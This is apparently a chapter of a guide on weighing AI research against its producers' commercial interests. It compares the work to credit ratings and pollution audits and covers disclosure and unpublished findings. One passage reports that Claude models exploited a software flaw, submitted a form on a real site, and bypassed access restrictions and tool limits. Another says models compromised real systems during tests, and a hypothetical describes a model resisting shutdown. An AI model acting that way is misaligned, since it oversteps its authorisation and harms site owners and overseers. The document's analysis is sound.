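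Adjusting a model can be good practice, because an experienced analyst may see something the model misses. Griffin and Tang therefore checked whether features such as insurance or an experienced manager explained the adjustments, and found that they did not. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more severe downgrades later, which is hard to reconcile with good judgement. The agency was also lenient in applying its own default standards. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA, the next grade down. After accounting for both problems, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

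The same economists also compared two departments of one agency in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011). The department that issued new ratings, and so brought in the fees, made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored CDOs afterwards. CDOs given more favourable assumptions were again more likely to be downgraded. Differences in expertise between agencies can't explain the gap in assumptions, since both departments belonged to the same agency.

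Shopping seems to account for only part of this. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that CDO tranches rated by a single agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if issuers had dropped the stricter agencies. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. They also found that an agency adjusted its results upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. They call it catering when an agency changes its own rating in this way to keep the business. Requiring a second rating would help against shopping but could do little to stop agencies from catering.

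The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) was an independent panel that reported in January 2011 on the causes of the crisis. At a hearing in June 2010, its chair said that Moody's had given AAA ratings to 42,625 mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. In 2006 the agency gave more than 30 of these ratings every working day, and 83% of that year's $869 billion in AAA mortgage securities were later downgraded. In its *Conclusions of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011), the panel said that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies.

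Froeba (2010), a former Moody's executive, also told the panel that senior managers had imposed a "cultural revolution" after Moody's became a separate public company in 2000, and that analysts lost their jobs for describing risks accurately. A former employee may have grievances, but the money at stake is well documented. A U.S. Senate investigation found that the three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex securities.

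Moody's chief executive instead argued in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* that the ratings would have held up if the economy had not deteriorated in an unprecedented and unanticipated way. A severe housing crash could explain why mortgage ratings did badly in general, but not why the CDOs with the largest upward adjustments did worse than the others.

The downgrades also make the failure look worse than the losses do. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed the payments on privately issued US mortgage securities, excluding CDOs, until the end of 2013. Those rated AAA had lost less than 6% of their value on average. That is a poor result for debt that is supposed to be almost free of risk, but far smaller than an 83% downgrade rate suggests. A downgrade is a change in the agency's opinion, and a downgraded security can still make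 every payment.

### The case for issuer-pays

Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, defends the system. Mandel compared 2006 ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs, two of the markets the crisis hit hardest, with defaults over the next ten years. The higher the original rating, the less often the securities defaulted. In Mandel's view, no agency can foresee the depth of the next recession, so investors should expect ratings only to rank risks correctly.

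But an investor needs more than a correct ranking. Suppose 20% of AAA securities default, along with 50% of BBB and 90% of B securities. The ranking is perfect, but a pension fund that bought AAA securities because it needed almost riskless debt has still been badly misled. Rules about what banks and insurers may hold also depend on a grade meaning roughly the same thing from year to year. Mandel's evidence therefore shows that the ratings contained information, but it doesn't rule out that they were inflated.

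Mandel also argues that investors recognise some of the bias. They trust a security less if only one agency has rated it, and they demand higher interest on bonds with inflated ratings. Their scepticism probably limits the damage in corporate bonds, but it worked less well for CDOs, whose interest rates at issuance did not reflect the gap between the two departments' assumptions.

The argument from private information is harder to test. Agencies do see confidential material, but they may not use it well, and investors may respond to a rating only because regulations require them to. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) argues that researchers can't separate the effects of information and regulation in modern ratings, so it studies the first ratings, from 1909.

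Raters paid by investors also have a conflict of interest. Investors may want a low rating before they buy a bond, because it raises the interest they receive, and a high rating once they own it. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher interest. A generous rating lets a regulated investor hold such a bond while setting aside less capital.

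### What the 2010 reforms changed

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US Congress tried to reduce the rating agencies' influence and increase oversight of them. It told regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. It created an Office of Credit Ratings within the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to inspect the agencies every year. It also removed some of the agencies' legal protections so that investors could more easily sue over misleading ratings. For securities built from pools of debt, Congress wanted the SEC to find a way to assign agencies so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The leading proposal was to select agencies at random, but the SEC never adopted it.

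Partnoy (2017) argues in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that the reforms failed because regulators did not carry them out. Many rules still referred to ratings, and institutions kept relying on them mechanically. The new office's inspectors found many failures, some in mortgage ratings, but the penalties were minimal. The office's reports didn't name the rating agencies responsible, which protected their reputations. The SEC undid the main changes to legal liability.

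This argument rests on a theory Partnoy has defended since 1999, that ratings are valuable mainly as "regulatory licences". If the law requires a rating before a pension fund can buy a bond, issuers will pay for one even if nobody believes it. The large agencies' continued profits after 2008 fit this theory better than the older view, which was that agencies survive because investors trust them and will eventually lose business if they issue bad ratings. Bush calls the US reforms partly successful but agrees that the SEC left the central conflict in place. The research on government debt also suggests that regulation can help, since agencies were less inclined to inflate ratings for market share when regulators put more pressure on them.

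### An experiment with environmental auditors

Nobody has tested random assignment in the ratings market, but researchers have run a randomised trial with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Existing rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to withdraw its licence for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that auditors were not taking all of them.

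Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, and 3ie, a funder of the research, gives the number in the new system as 233. The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. The new system had four parts:

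1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Independent technical teams repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a few weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the technical teams.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For one harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system reduced false passes by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants in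 the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. This matters for credit ratings because Mandel objects that a randomly assigned agency would have little reason to do careful work. Gujarat's auditors did, since someone might repeat their measurements and their pay came to depend on the result. A rating of a 20-year bond can't be checked in the same way within a few weeks.

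### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The closest AI equivalent to issuer-pays ratings is an evaluation by an outside group that the lab chooses and that depends on the lab for income or access to the model. Arena, for instance, sells evaluations to labs whose models it also ranks. A system card written by a lab's own staff is more like a company rating its own bonds, and the evidence on ratings applies to it less directly.

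Rating shopping has a close parallel in AI testing. A lab can try several benchmarks or outside testers and publicise the most favourable result, and it gains most when the tests disagree. Tests of loosely defined behaviours such as flattery or deception may disagree more than rating agencies do about a company's debts. As in the example with three agencies, the published result could be too favourable even if every tester were honest.

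The comparison is weaker in one respect, because later events test credit ratings but never test most findings about AI behaviour. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, which is how Becker and Milbourn could measure the decline in S&P's predictions, though agencies rate many bonds ten or twenty years before the final repayment is due. If a lab reports that its model deceives users in 1% of conversations, no later event will settle whether the true figure was 1% or 3%, and the lab may have replaced the model within months. Evaluators may therefore have less to fear from being wrong than rating agencies do, which weakens the argument that reputation will keep them honest.

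Regulators also wrote ratings into their rules, and Partnoy argues that this is why the agencies kept their customers after 2008. Most AI evaluations have no comparable legal role, so a lab's customers can ignore an evaluator they no longer trust. Proposals to license AI verifiers could, if adopted, give evaluations a similar role.

Tests of AI models are usually cheap to repeat, and in this respect AI evaluation is more like the pollution audits in Gujarat than like credit rating. A second team could recheck a random sample of an evaluator's results, much as the technical teams repeated the pollution readings.

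## Working out which result would benefit the producer

An alarming finding about AI can help one producer and hurt another, so a reader has to work out which way each producer is likely to be biased, preferably before reading its findings.

Critics can easily invent a motive for a result after seeing it. If a lab reports that its model rarely deceives people, a critic can say the lab wants to sell the model, and if the lab reports frequent deception, the same critic can say it wants the model to look powerful. An explanation that fits either result gives no reason to doubt the one reported. A prediction made before seeing the result is informative when it turns out right, because it could have been wrong.

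### Listing the interests

Knowing only the producer's name and the question it studied, write down four things:

1. **Customers:** who pays the producer, and which result would lead them to pay more?
2. **Investors:** who has put money in or might do so soon, and what do they hope to hear?
3. **Competitors:** whose products would look worse, and does the study test them?
4. **Pending regulation:** which rules are lawmakers considering, and whom would those rules cost most?

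The reader can note next to each incentive which result it would reward and how soon. A contract that a customer might sign this month is a stronger incentive than a law that might pass in three years.

Suppose that a lab, a security startup and a consultancy each study how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) do things at work that nobody authorised. Their lists might look like this:

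| | Lab testing its own agent | Startup selling AI security | Consultancy advising on AI adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | A low rate, so that businesses trust the agent | A high rate that its product can reduce | A rate that calls for advice but doesn't end the project |
| Investors | A low rate and signs of great ability | A widespread and growing problem | Years of demand for help |
| Competitors | A lower rate than rival agents have | Failures that rival products miss | Results from data that rivals don't have |
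| Pending regulation | Depends on the rule | A high rate, if the rule would require protection | A high rate, if the rule would create compliance work |

The lab's list mostly predicts a low rate. The startup's list predicts a high rate, but not one so high that customers give up on AI and no longer need to protect it. The consultancy gains most from a mixed result, in which AI works well for well-organised companies and disappoints the rest.

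If the published result matches the prediction, the reader has reason to examine the method closely and knows which choices to check first. A startup that reports a high rate, for example, may have counted trivial actions as unauthorised. If the result goes against the prediction, commercial bias is less of a concern, but the study can still contain ordinary mistakes.

Research by AI's critics also needs a list of the results that would benefit its producers. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, points out that a philosophy article on AI is far more likely to be published if it criticises the technology. AI has also made academics' teaching harder and may lower their status. On this account, a professor who has never taken company money still has something to gain from a result that reflects badly on AI. The essay discloses a grant on AI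 and politics from two non-industry funders.

### When a lab reports that its own model is dangerous

The list above doesn't explain why labs regularly publish alarming findings about their own models. Critics have offered several explanations, which *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) groups into three and rejects: calling a model dangerous advertises its ability, talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism, and fear brings regulation that only a few large companies can survive.

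The most common accusation is that AI companies stand to benefit from regulation. Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025) describes a "cynical interpretation" in which industry leaders stress the risks so that regulators will turn to them for guidance, giving the companies more control over their own oversight. Stokel-Walker's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) notes that the big US labs are issuing warnings just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, erode their commercial lead. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites as a precedent the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which went 40 years without approving a new major airline.

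The idea that alarming findings are advertising explains some findings better than others. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because the model was good at hacking, and buyers can infer from this that it is also good at programming. A finding that a model ignores restrictions gives buyers reason to think it may be unsafe to give it a password. A reader should therefore ask whether an alarming finding is about what the model can do or about whether it follows instructions.

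The regulatory explanation depends on the rule in question. A law that requires audits of only the largest developers would burden the labs that issue the warnings, while a ban on downloadable models would hurt their rivals. Companies can also gain by downplaying harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by insisting that the evidence of harm was too weak. Readers therefore need to know which rule a lab supports and who would have to comply before they can predict which result would serve its wish to influence regulation. The timing that Stokel-Walker points to is weak evidence by itself, since models were becoming more capable over the same period, which would have prompted more warnings anyway.

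Alexander's first argument against these charges is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented at major AI conferences, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Some employees have also given up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

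Academics are less independent than this suggests. Hiscott cites a 2020 study which found that 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. But old research grants seem unlikely to explain why people would resign and forfeit shares. Not all company leaders warn of danger, either. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who runs a $3 billion AI company, is not worried.

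The second argument is that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the risk that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the concern to sell Claude. The concern could still have commercial use today, because a sincere belief can also be profitable, and a company can choose when to publicise it. Alexander also argues that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", but whether he is right depends on whether warnings win or lose customers.

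Alexander also has a position in this debate, as a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI development may end in catastrophe. But both main arguments rest on facts that others can check, and together they make it unlikely that the companies made up the danger.

Evidence that researchers are sincere does little to show that a particular finding is correct, because people who sincerely expect AI to be dangerous may design tests that are likely to show danger. Critics' charges of commercial motives have the same limitation. Suppose a lab reports that its model resisted being shut down in 12 of 100 test runs, and a leaked email then shows that the marketing department chose the publication date. The email explains the timing but doesn't change the test result. To cast doubt on the finding, a critic would have to show that the test was unrealistic, that the scoring was wrong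 or that the lab had left out other runs.

### When an admission adds credibility

People seldom invent facts that damage themselves, so an admission can deserve more trust than a boast. American courts, for example, usually exclude second-hand statements, but they can allow one so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. In 1994 the Supreme Court limited this exception to the damaging remarks themselves. If a man admits that he was carrying cocaine and adds that it belonged to someone else, the admission doesn't make the second claim more credible.

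A reader can divide a company's report in the same way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic also said that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than incidents it had reported earlier.

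Three questions help to judge how much credibility the damaging part deserves.

Anthropic's admission that Claude bypassed site limits during internal tests could have hurt the company. Anthropic sells agents to businesses, which fear agents that work around restrictions, and it was about to offer its shares to the public. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That makes testing harder, so it is a more convincing sign of concern than an apology would be. But Anthropic presents itself as a safety company, and openness about failures supports that reputation.

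The facts might have come out anyway. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, and any of them could then have made the cases public. Investors can also sue a company for leaving out important facts when it sells shares. Both possibilities make the report look less voluntary, but a company that expects exposure still has little reason to invent misconduct.

The agencies could check Anthropic's account against their own records. Other outsiders could check much less, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have.

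Together, the answers make it very likely that the events happened. They don't support the claim that the impact was minimal, which benefits the company and needs its own evidence.

An honest admission can also be incomplete. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the company's explanation, a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluator METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, wider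 search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as severe. The July report was therefore reliable evidence of at least three incidents, but not of the total. The prospect of outside review by METR may have made the count more accurate.

Proposals need a different test from admissions, because a company may lose nothing by making a proposal until someone acts on it. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, notes that the company had just reached a valuation of $965 billion and had confidentially begun the process of listing its shares. A pause would limit Anthropic's growth, but if it bound every lab, it could also protect a leading lab's position. The statement is better evidence of sincerity if the company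 supports a specific rule that would hurt its business more than its rivals'.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed its registration statement with US regulators, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI was still privately owned when Anthropic filed, and Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, expected Anthropic to go public first.

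Employees of both companies had a financial stake before any listing, but a listing makes shares much easier to sell. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. A reader of Anthropic's research should therefore assume that the researchers may own shares whose price could move on the day they publish. For the investor line of the list, a reader can also check whether a finding appeared shortly before a share sale or a quarterly report.

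A listing also gives outsiders better information. The prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to possible investors, covers its income, dependencies and risks, and investors can sue if it is misleading. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with AI agents. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) highlights another warning in the prospectus, that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

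Risk warnings in an AI company's prospectus deserve only a little extra weight as admissions against interest. Lawyers include them to protect the company from lawsuits, so they have a reason to list even remote risks. The same threat of lawsuits could discourage a listed company from exaggerating how safe its models are, and could also make its lawyers more cautious about what researchers may publish.

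Daily share prices may eventually help settle part of the dispute about alarming findings. If such findings make Anthropic's models look more capable, its shares should tend to rise relative to those of similar companies on the days it publishes them. If they frighten customers, the shares should tend to fall. A few weeks of trading is too little to tell, and most findings appear alongside a new product or other news that also moves the price.

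### Finding interests that the authors did not mention

The list is reliable only if the reader knows who paid for the research, and a paper may not disclose an important funder. This happened with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, but early versions of the paper did not mention this. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%.

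Most people learned of the arrangement in January 2025, after an online post drew attention to it. Epoch AI then explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and accepted that it should have been more open. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's role. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. None of this showed that the 25% was wrong, but people who read the score in December would have wanted to know that the company being tested had paid for the test and seen most of the answers.

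Papers can also omit their authors' company ties. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* argued that governments should demand strong evidence before committing to strict AI rules. Casper and colleagues looked up its 17 authors and found that five had company ties the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded companies that future rules might affect. The article later gained a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations", which did not identify the authors or the companies. Some of the people who argued for waiting could therefore have benefited from the delay, though this doesn't refute their argument, which readers can assess for themselves.

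An outsider can find many such ties in under half an hour:

1. Read the acknowledgements and footnotes in every version of the paper, since authors sometimes add a funder later.
2. Look up each author's current and recent jobs and compare them with the affiliations on the paper.
3. Check the producer's website for customers, partners and donors, and search the labs' announcements for the producer's name.
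4. Ask who paid for anything expensive, such as computing power, access to models or hundreds of original test questions.

This search would probably have uncovered the five authors' company ties, because people seldom hide that they founded a company. It would not have uncovered OpenAI's role in FrontierMath before the acknowledgement appeared, although the fourth question might have raised suspicion. It also cannot find privately held shares or a spouse's job at a lab, so readers depend on authors to disclose them.

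### What disclosure rules ask of authors

One recent checklist, GUIDE-LLM, asks about nearly all of these interests. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, introduced it in July 2026 for studies that use language models as tools or test the models themselves. First, 68 experts rated a pool of possible items, and then 80 experts voted on a revised list. Fourteen items, including one on competing interests, received the required share of more than two-thirds of the votes. Some authors were also on the expert panel, and two authors worked for Microsoft, which the checklist names as a company with an interest in language models.

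The competing-interests item in *GUIDE-LLM* covers past and present funding, joint research, free computing power or model access, current and former jobs, shares, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models. Authors should disclose these ties whether or not they believe the research was affected, which is sensible because people are poor judges of their own bias.

A completed checklist can still leave gaps. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether explanations written by OpenAI models help people understand charts, and its entire answer to this item is "No funding or collaboration with LLM developers." That covers funding and joint research but not shares, former jobs, relatives or free access to models. There may have been nothing else to declare, but a reader can't tell. Comparing the answer with the question shows which interests remain unknown.

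An author's employer may be relevant even if it is outside the AI industry. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) studied how models rate and choose between financial gains and losses. Marks works for the banking group NatWest and disclosed this on the first page, adding that the bank had no role in the research. The disclosure is useful even though NatWest doesn't develop language models, because a bank might want to use AI for financial decisions.

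Philosophers are now debating similar rules. In an open letter with more than 150 signatories, a group of them asked journals to require authors to disclose ties to AI companies. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* argues that disclosure is needed even though readers can check a philosophical argument for themselves, because they can't see which questions the author avoided or which objections got too little space. Funding can also skew a whole literature without compromising any single article, if companies pay people who already hold convenient views and their work then becomes more visible.

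The essay's author supports disclosure but objects to parts of the letter. The author thinks that asking about close personal relationships with company employees goes too far, and that a failure to disclose may call for a correction rather than a retraction. The author also worries that disclosure could be used to identify and shun people with unpopular views, and argues that the same rules should apply to all outside funders, including charitable foundations with political aims.

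## Finding out what was not studied, not released or not reported

Once readers know which results would hurt a producer, they can check whether such results are missing. The producer may never have studied the question, may have studied it and kept the work private, or may have published a study but left out the attempts that went badly. Each possibility requires a different search.

### Questions nobody studied

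Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for neglected topics in 9,439 papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). The papers were published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The team used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety or reliability. The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to this subject than the universities did (16% against 12%), but their work on it concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release.

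The team searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words such as "misinformation", "clinician" and "persuasion" to see how much research dealt with risks that arise once people are using the models. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper. By this count, 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) mentioned one of these high-stakes topics, compared with 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%).

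| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Behaviour such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

Universities published about 2.3 papers on generative AI for every company paper. They published six or seven times as many as companies on medicine and misinformation, but almost the same number on invented facts and coding errors. Companies therefore wrote about errors twice as often as universities did, relative to their total output. This pattern fits a commercial explanation, because a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is easier to sell. Without the papers on errors, the companies' share would be about 3% and the universities' about 5%.

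These counts are rough because a keyword search misses papers that use different words for the same thing, and the team left out system cards, where labs report much of their testing. Nobody knows what the right share would be, and 6% is also low. Universities may neglect these topics partly because the companies hold the records of real conversations. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to those records. They belong to a project on AI disclosure and would benefit from the access, so they too have an interest in finding a gap. They name the three foundations that funded them.

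A reader can do a smaller version of this search in an hour by listing the harms that appear in lawsuits, news reports and the company's own risk documents, then searching its research pages for each one. Character.AI, for instance, faces lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them, but none of the 22 papers on behaviour in the table dealt with addiction or with relationships between people and chatbots. An empty search doesn't show that a company is hiding something, but it does leave open the possibility that "there is no evidence of harm" only means nobody has published a study.

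### How funding can bias a field without corrupting anyone

Funders can also influence which methods a field uses. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A group at Harvard tracked whether patients survived, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

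Drug companies funded Morganroth and others who used the quicker method. The money helped them publish prolifically, and some went on to write textbooks and advise the FDA. Morganroth had held the same views before he was funded. When Robert Winkle, another funded researcher, found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

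Perhaps the money did sway these researchers without their noticing. To find out whether a field could go wrong even if it didn't, Holman and Bruner built a computer model of 20 scientists who compare two options. No treatment succeeds 50% of the time, and the company's drug succeeds 45% of the time. The model runs in rounds:

1. Each scientist tests whichever option they believe is better, using a method of their own that makes each option look somewhat better or worse than it is.
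2. They update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. The company pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method makes the drug look good enough. In the main simulations, the method had to add more than 3 percentage points to the drug's true success rate.
4. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of one who remains. Scientists who run more trials are more likely to be the one the newcomer copies.

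In the last step, the bias spreads. Suppose 19 scientists remain and each runs 75 trials a round. Each has a 5% chance of passing on their method. If the company pays one of them to run 100 more trials, that scientist's chance rises to about 11%.

In the model, company funding made the scientists less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made this worse, even though nobody lied or changed their views for money. The effect depends on the scientists disagreeing about methods to begin with, because otherwise the company has nobody to favour. Adding an independent funder didn't necessarily help. When the funder rewarded the most productive scientists, it often gave more money to those the company had already made productive. The outcome improved if the funder ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity.

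The model shows that this kind of bias is possible, not that it has happened in AI research. The conditions for it exist there, since researchers disagree about how to measure flattery or deception, and labs decide who gets jobs, computing power and early access to AI models. A foundation with a preferred method could have the same effect as a company. Strauss and colleagues argue that a philosophy focused on unlikely but catastrophic risks has shaped both company and university research. Donors who share that philosophy could strengthen its influence by funding people who already agree with it.

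A reader can look for this bias by asking whether there is another respected way to measure the behaviour, whether it gives a different answer, and who funds the people who use it. Checking the honesty of individual authors won't reveal the bias.

### Studies that stay inside the company

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers also said that the company had held back work in which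 Google's own models did worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. They said it had also held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies still allowed its teams to publish and contribute to research.

A similar dispute at OpenAI concerned research on jobs and the economy. In December 2025 WIRED reported that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two members of the economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

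OpenAI answered that its economists still publish rigorous analysis. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* also describes a memo, written after Cunningham left, in which chief strategy officer Jason Kwon said the company should build solutions to AI's problems as well as identify them. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but making it a condition for publishing would delay findings that nobody yet knows how to act on. A former OpenAI policy researcher described such a condition in *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 online post, saying that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

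The post also collects conflicting accounts from other staff. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company publishes most of its research on extreme risks. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance to such research on several projects. Two Anthropic researchers said that staff were largely free to publish but that not everything was worth the effort of publishing. Neither current nor former staff are a fair sample, because employees who left over a dispute are more likely to describe restrictions and those who stayed have reasons to defend their employer. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI, made a milder criticism under his own name when he left in 2024, saying that it was hard to be impartial inside the organisation, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*.

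According to the post, ordinary reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work. Staff are short of time, small engineering improvements don't make a paper, and details of a successful attack could help criminals. Some results could also help competitors build more capable models, which gives a company both a safety reason and a commercial reason to withhold them.

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company in 2026, but the departure is not evidence of hidden results. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson said that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The essay also argued that releasing products and fixing problems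 afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson repeated the criticism of a broken culture to NPR, in Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI said that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

As these outlets report it, the complaint is about speed and care. It is a reason to wonder whether a system card's writers had time to investigate a strange result, but not to assume that OpenAI removed findings from the 12 reports.

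Outsiders can look for traces of unreleased work. They can compare a new system card with the previous one and note any test that has disappeared. They can also check whether a company has published what it promised, as Fortune (2025) did with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 2 April Google DeepMind told the magazine that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it had not published one. OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch.

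### When silence implies bad news

If a company has a result and doesn't publish it, a reader may suspect that the result is bad. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out an argument for this suspicion in 1981. Suppose five labs have measured how often their chatbots make up a source, and the rates are 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Readers know these five rates and that every lab has run the test, but not which lab got which result.

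1. If all five labs stay silent, readers expect 6% from each, the average. The labs with 2% and 4% look better if they publish, so they do.
2. The three silent labs now average 8%, so the lab with 6% publishes.
3. The last two average 9%, so the lab with 8% publishes.
4. Only the lab with 10% is still silent, and readers can work out its rate.

Economists call this process unravelling. In theory, it leads companies to reveal almost everything even when no law requires it, and only those with the worst results stay silent.

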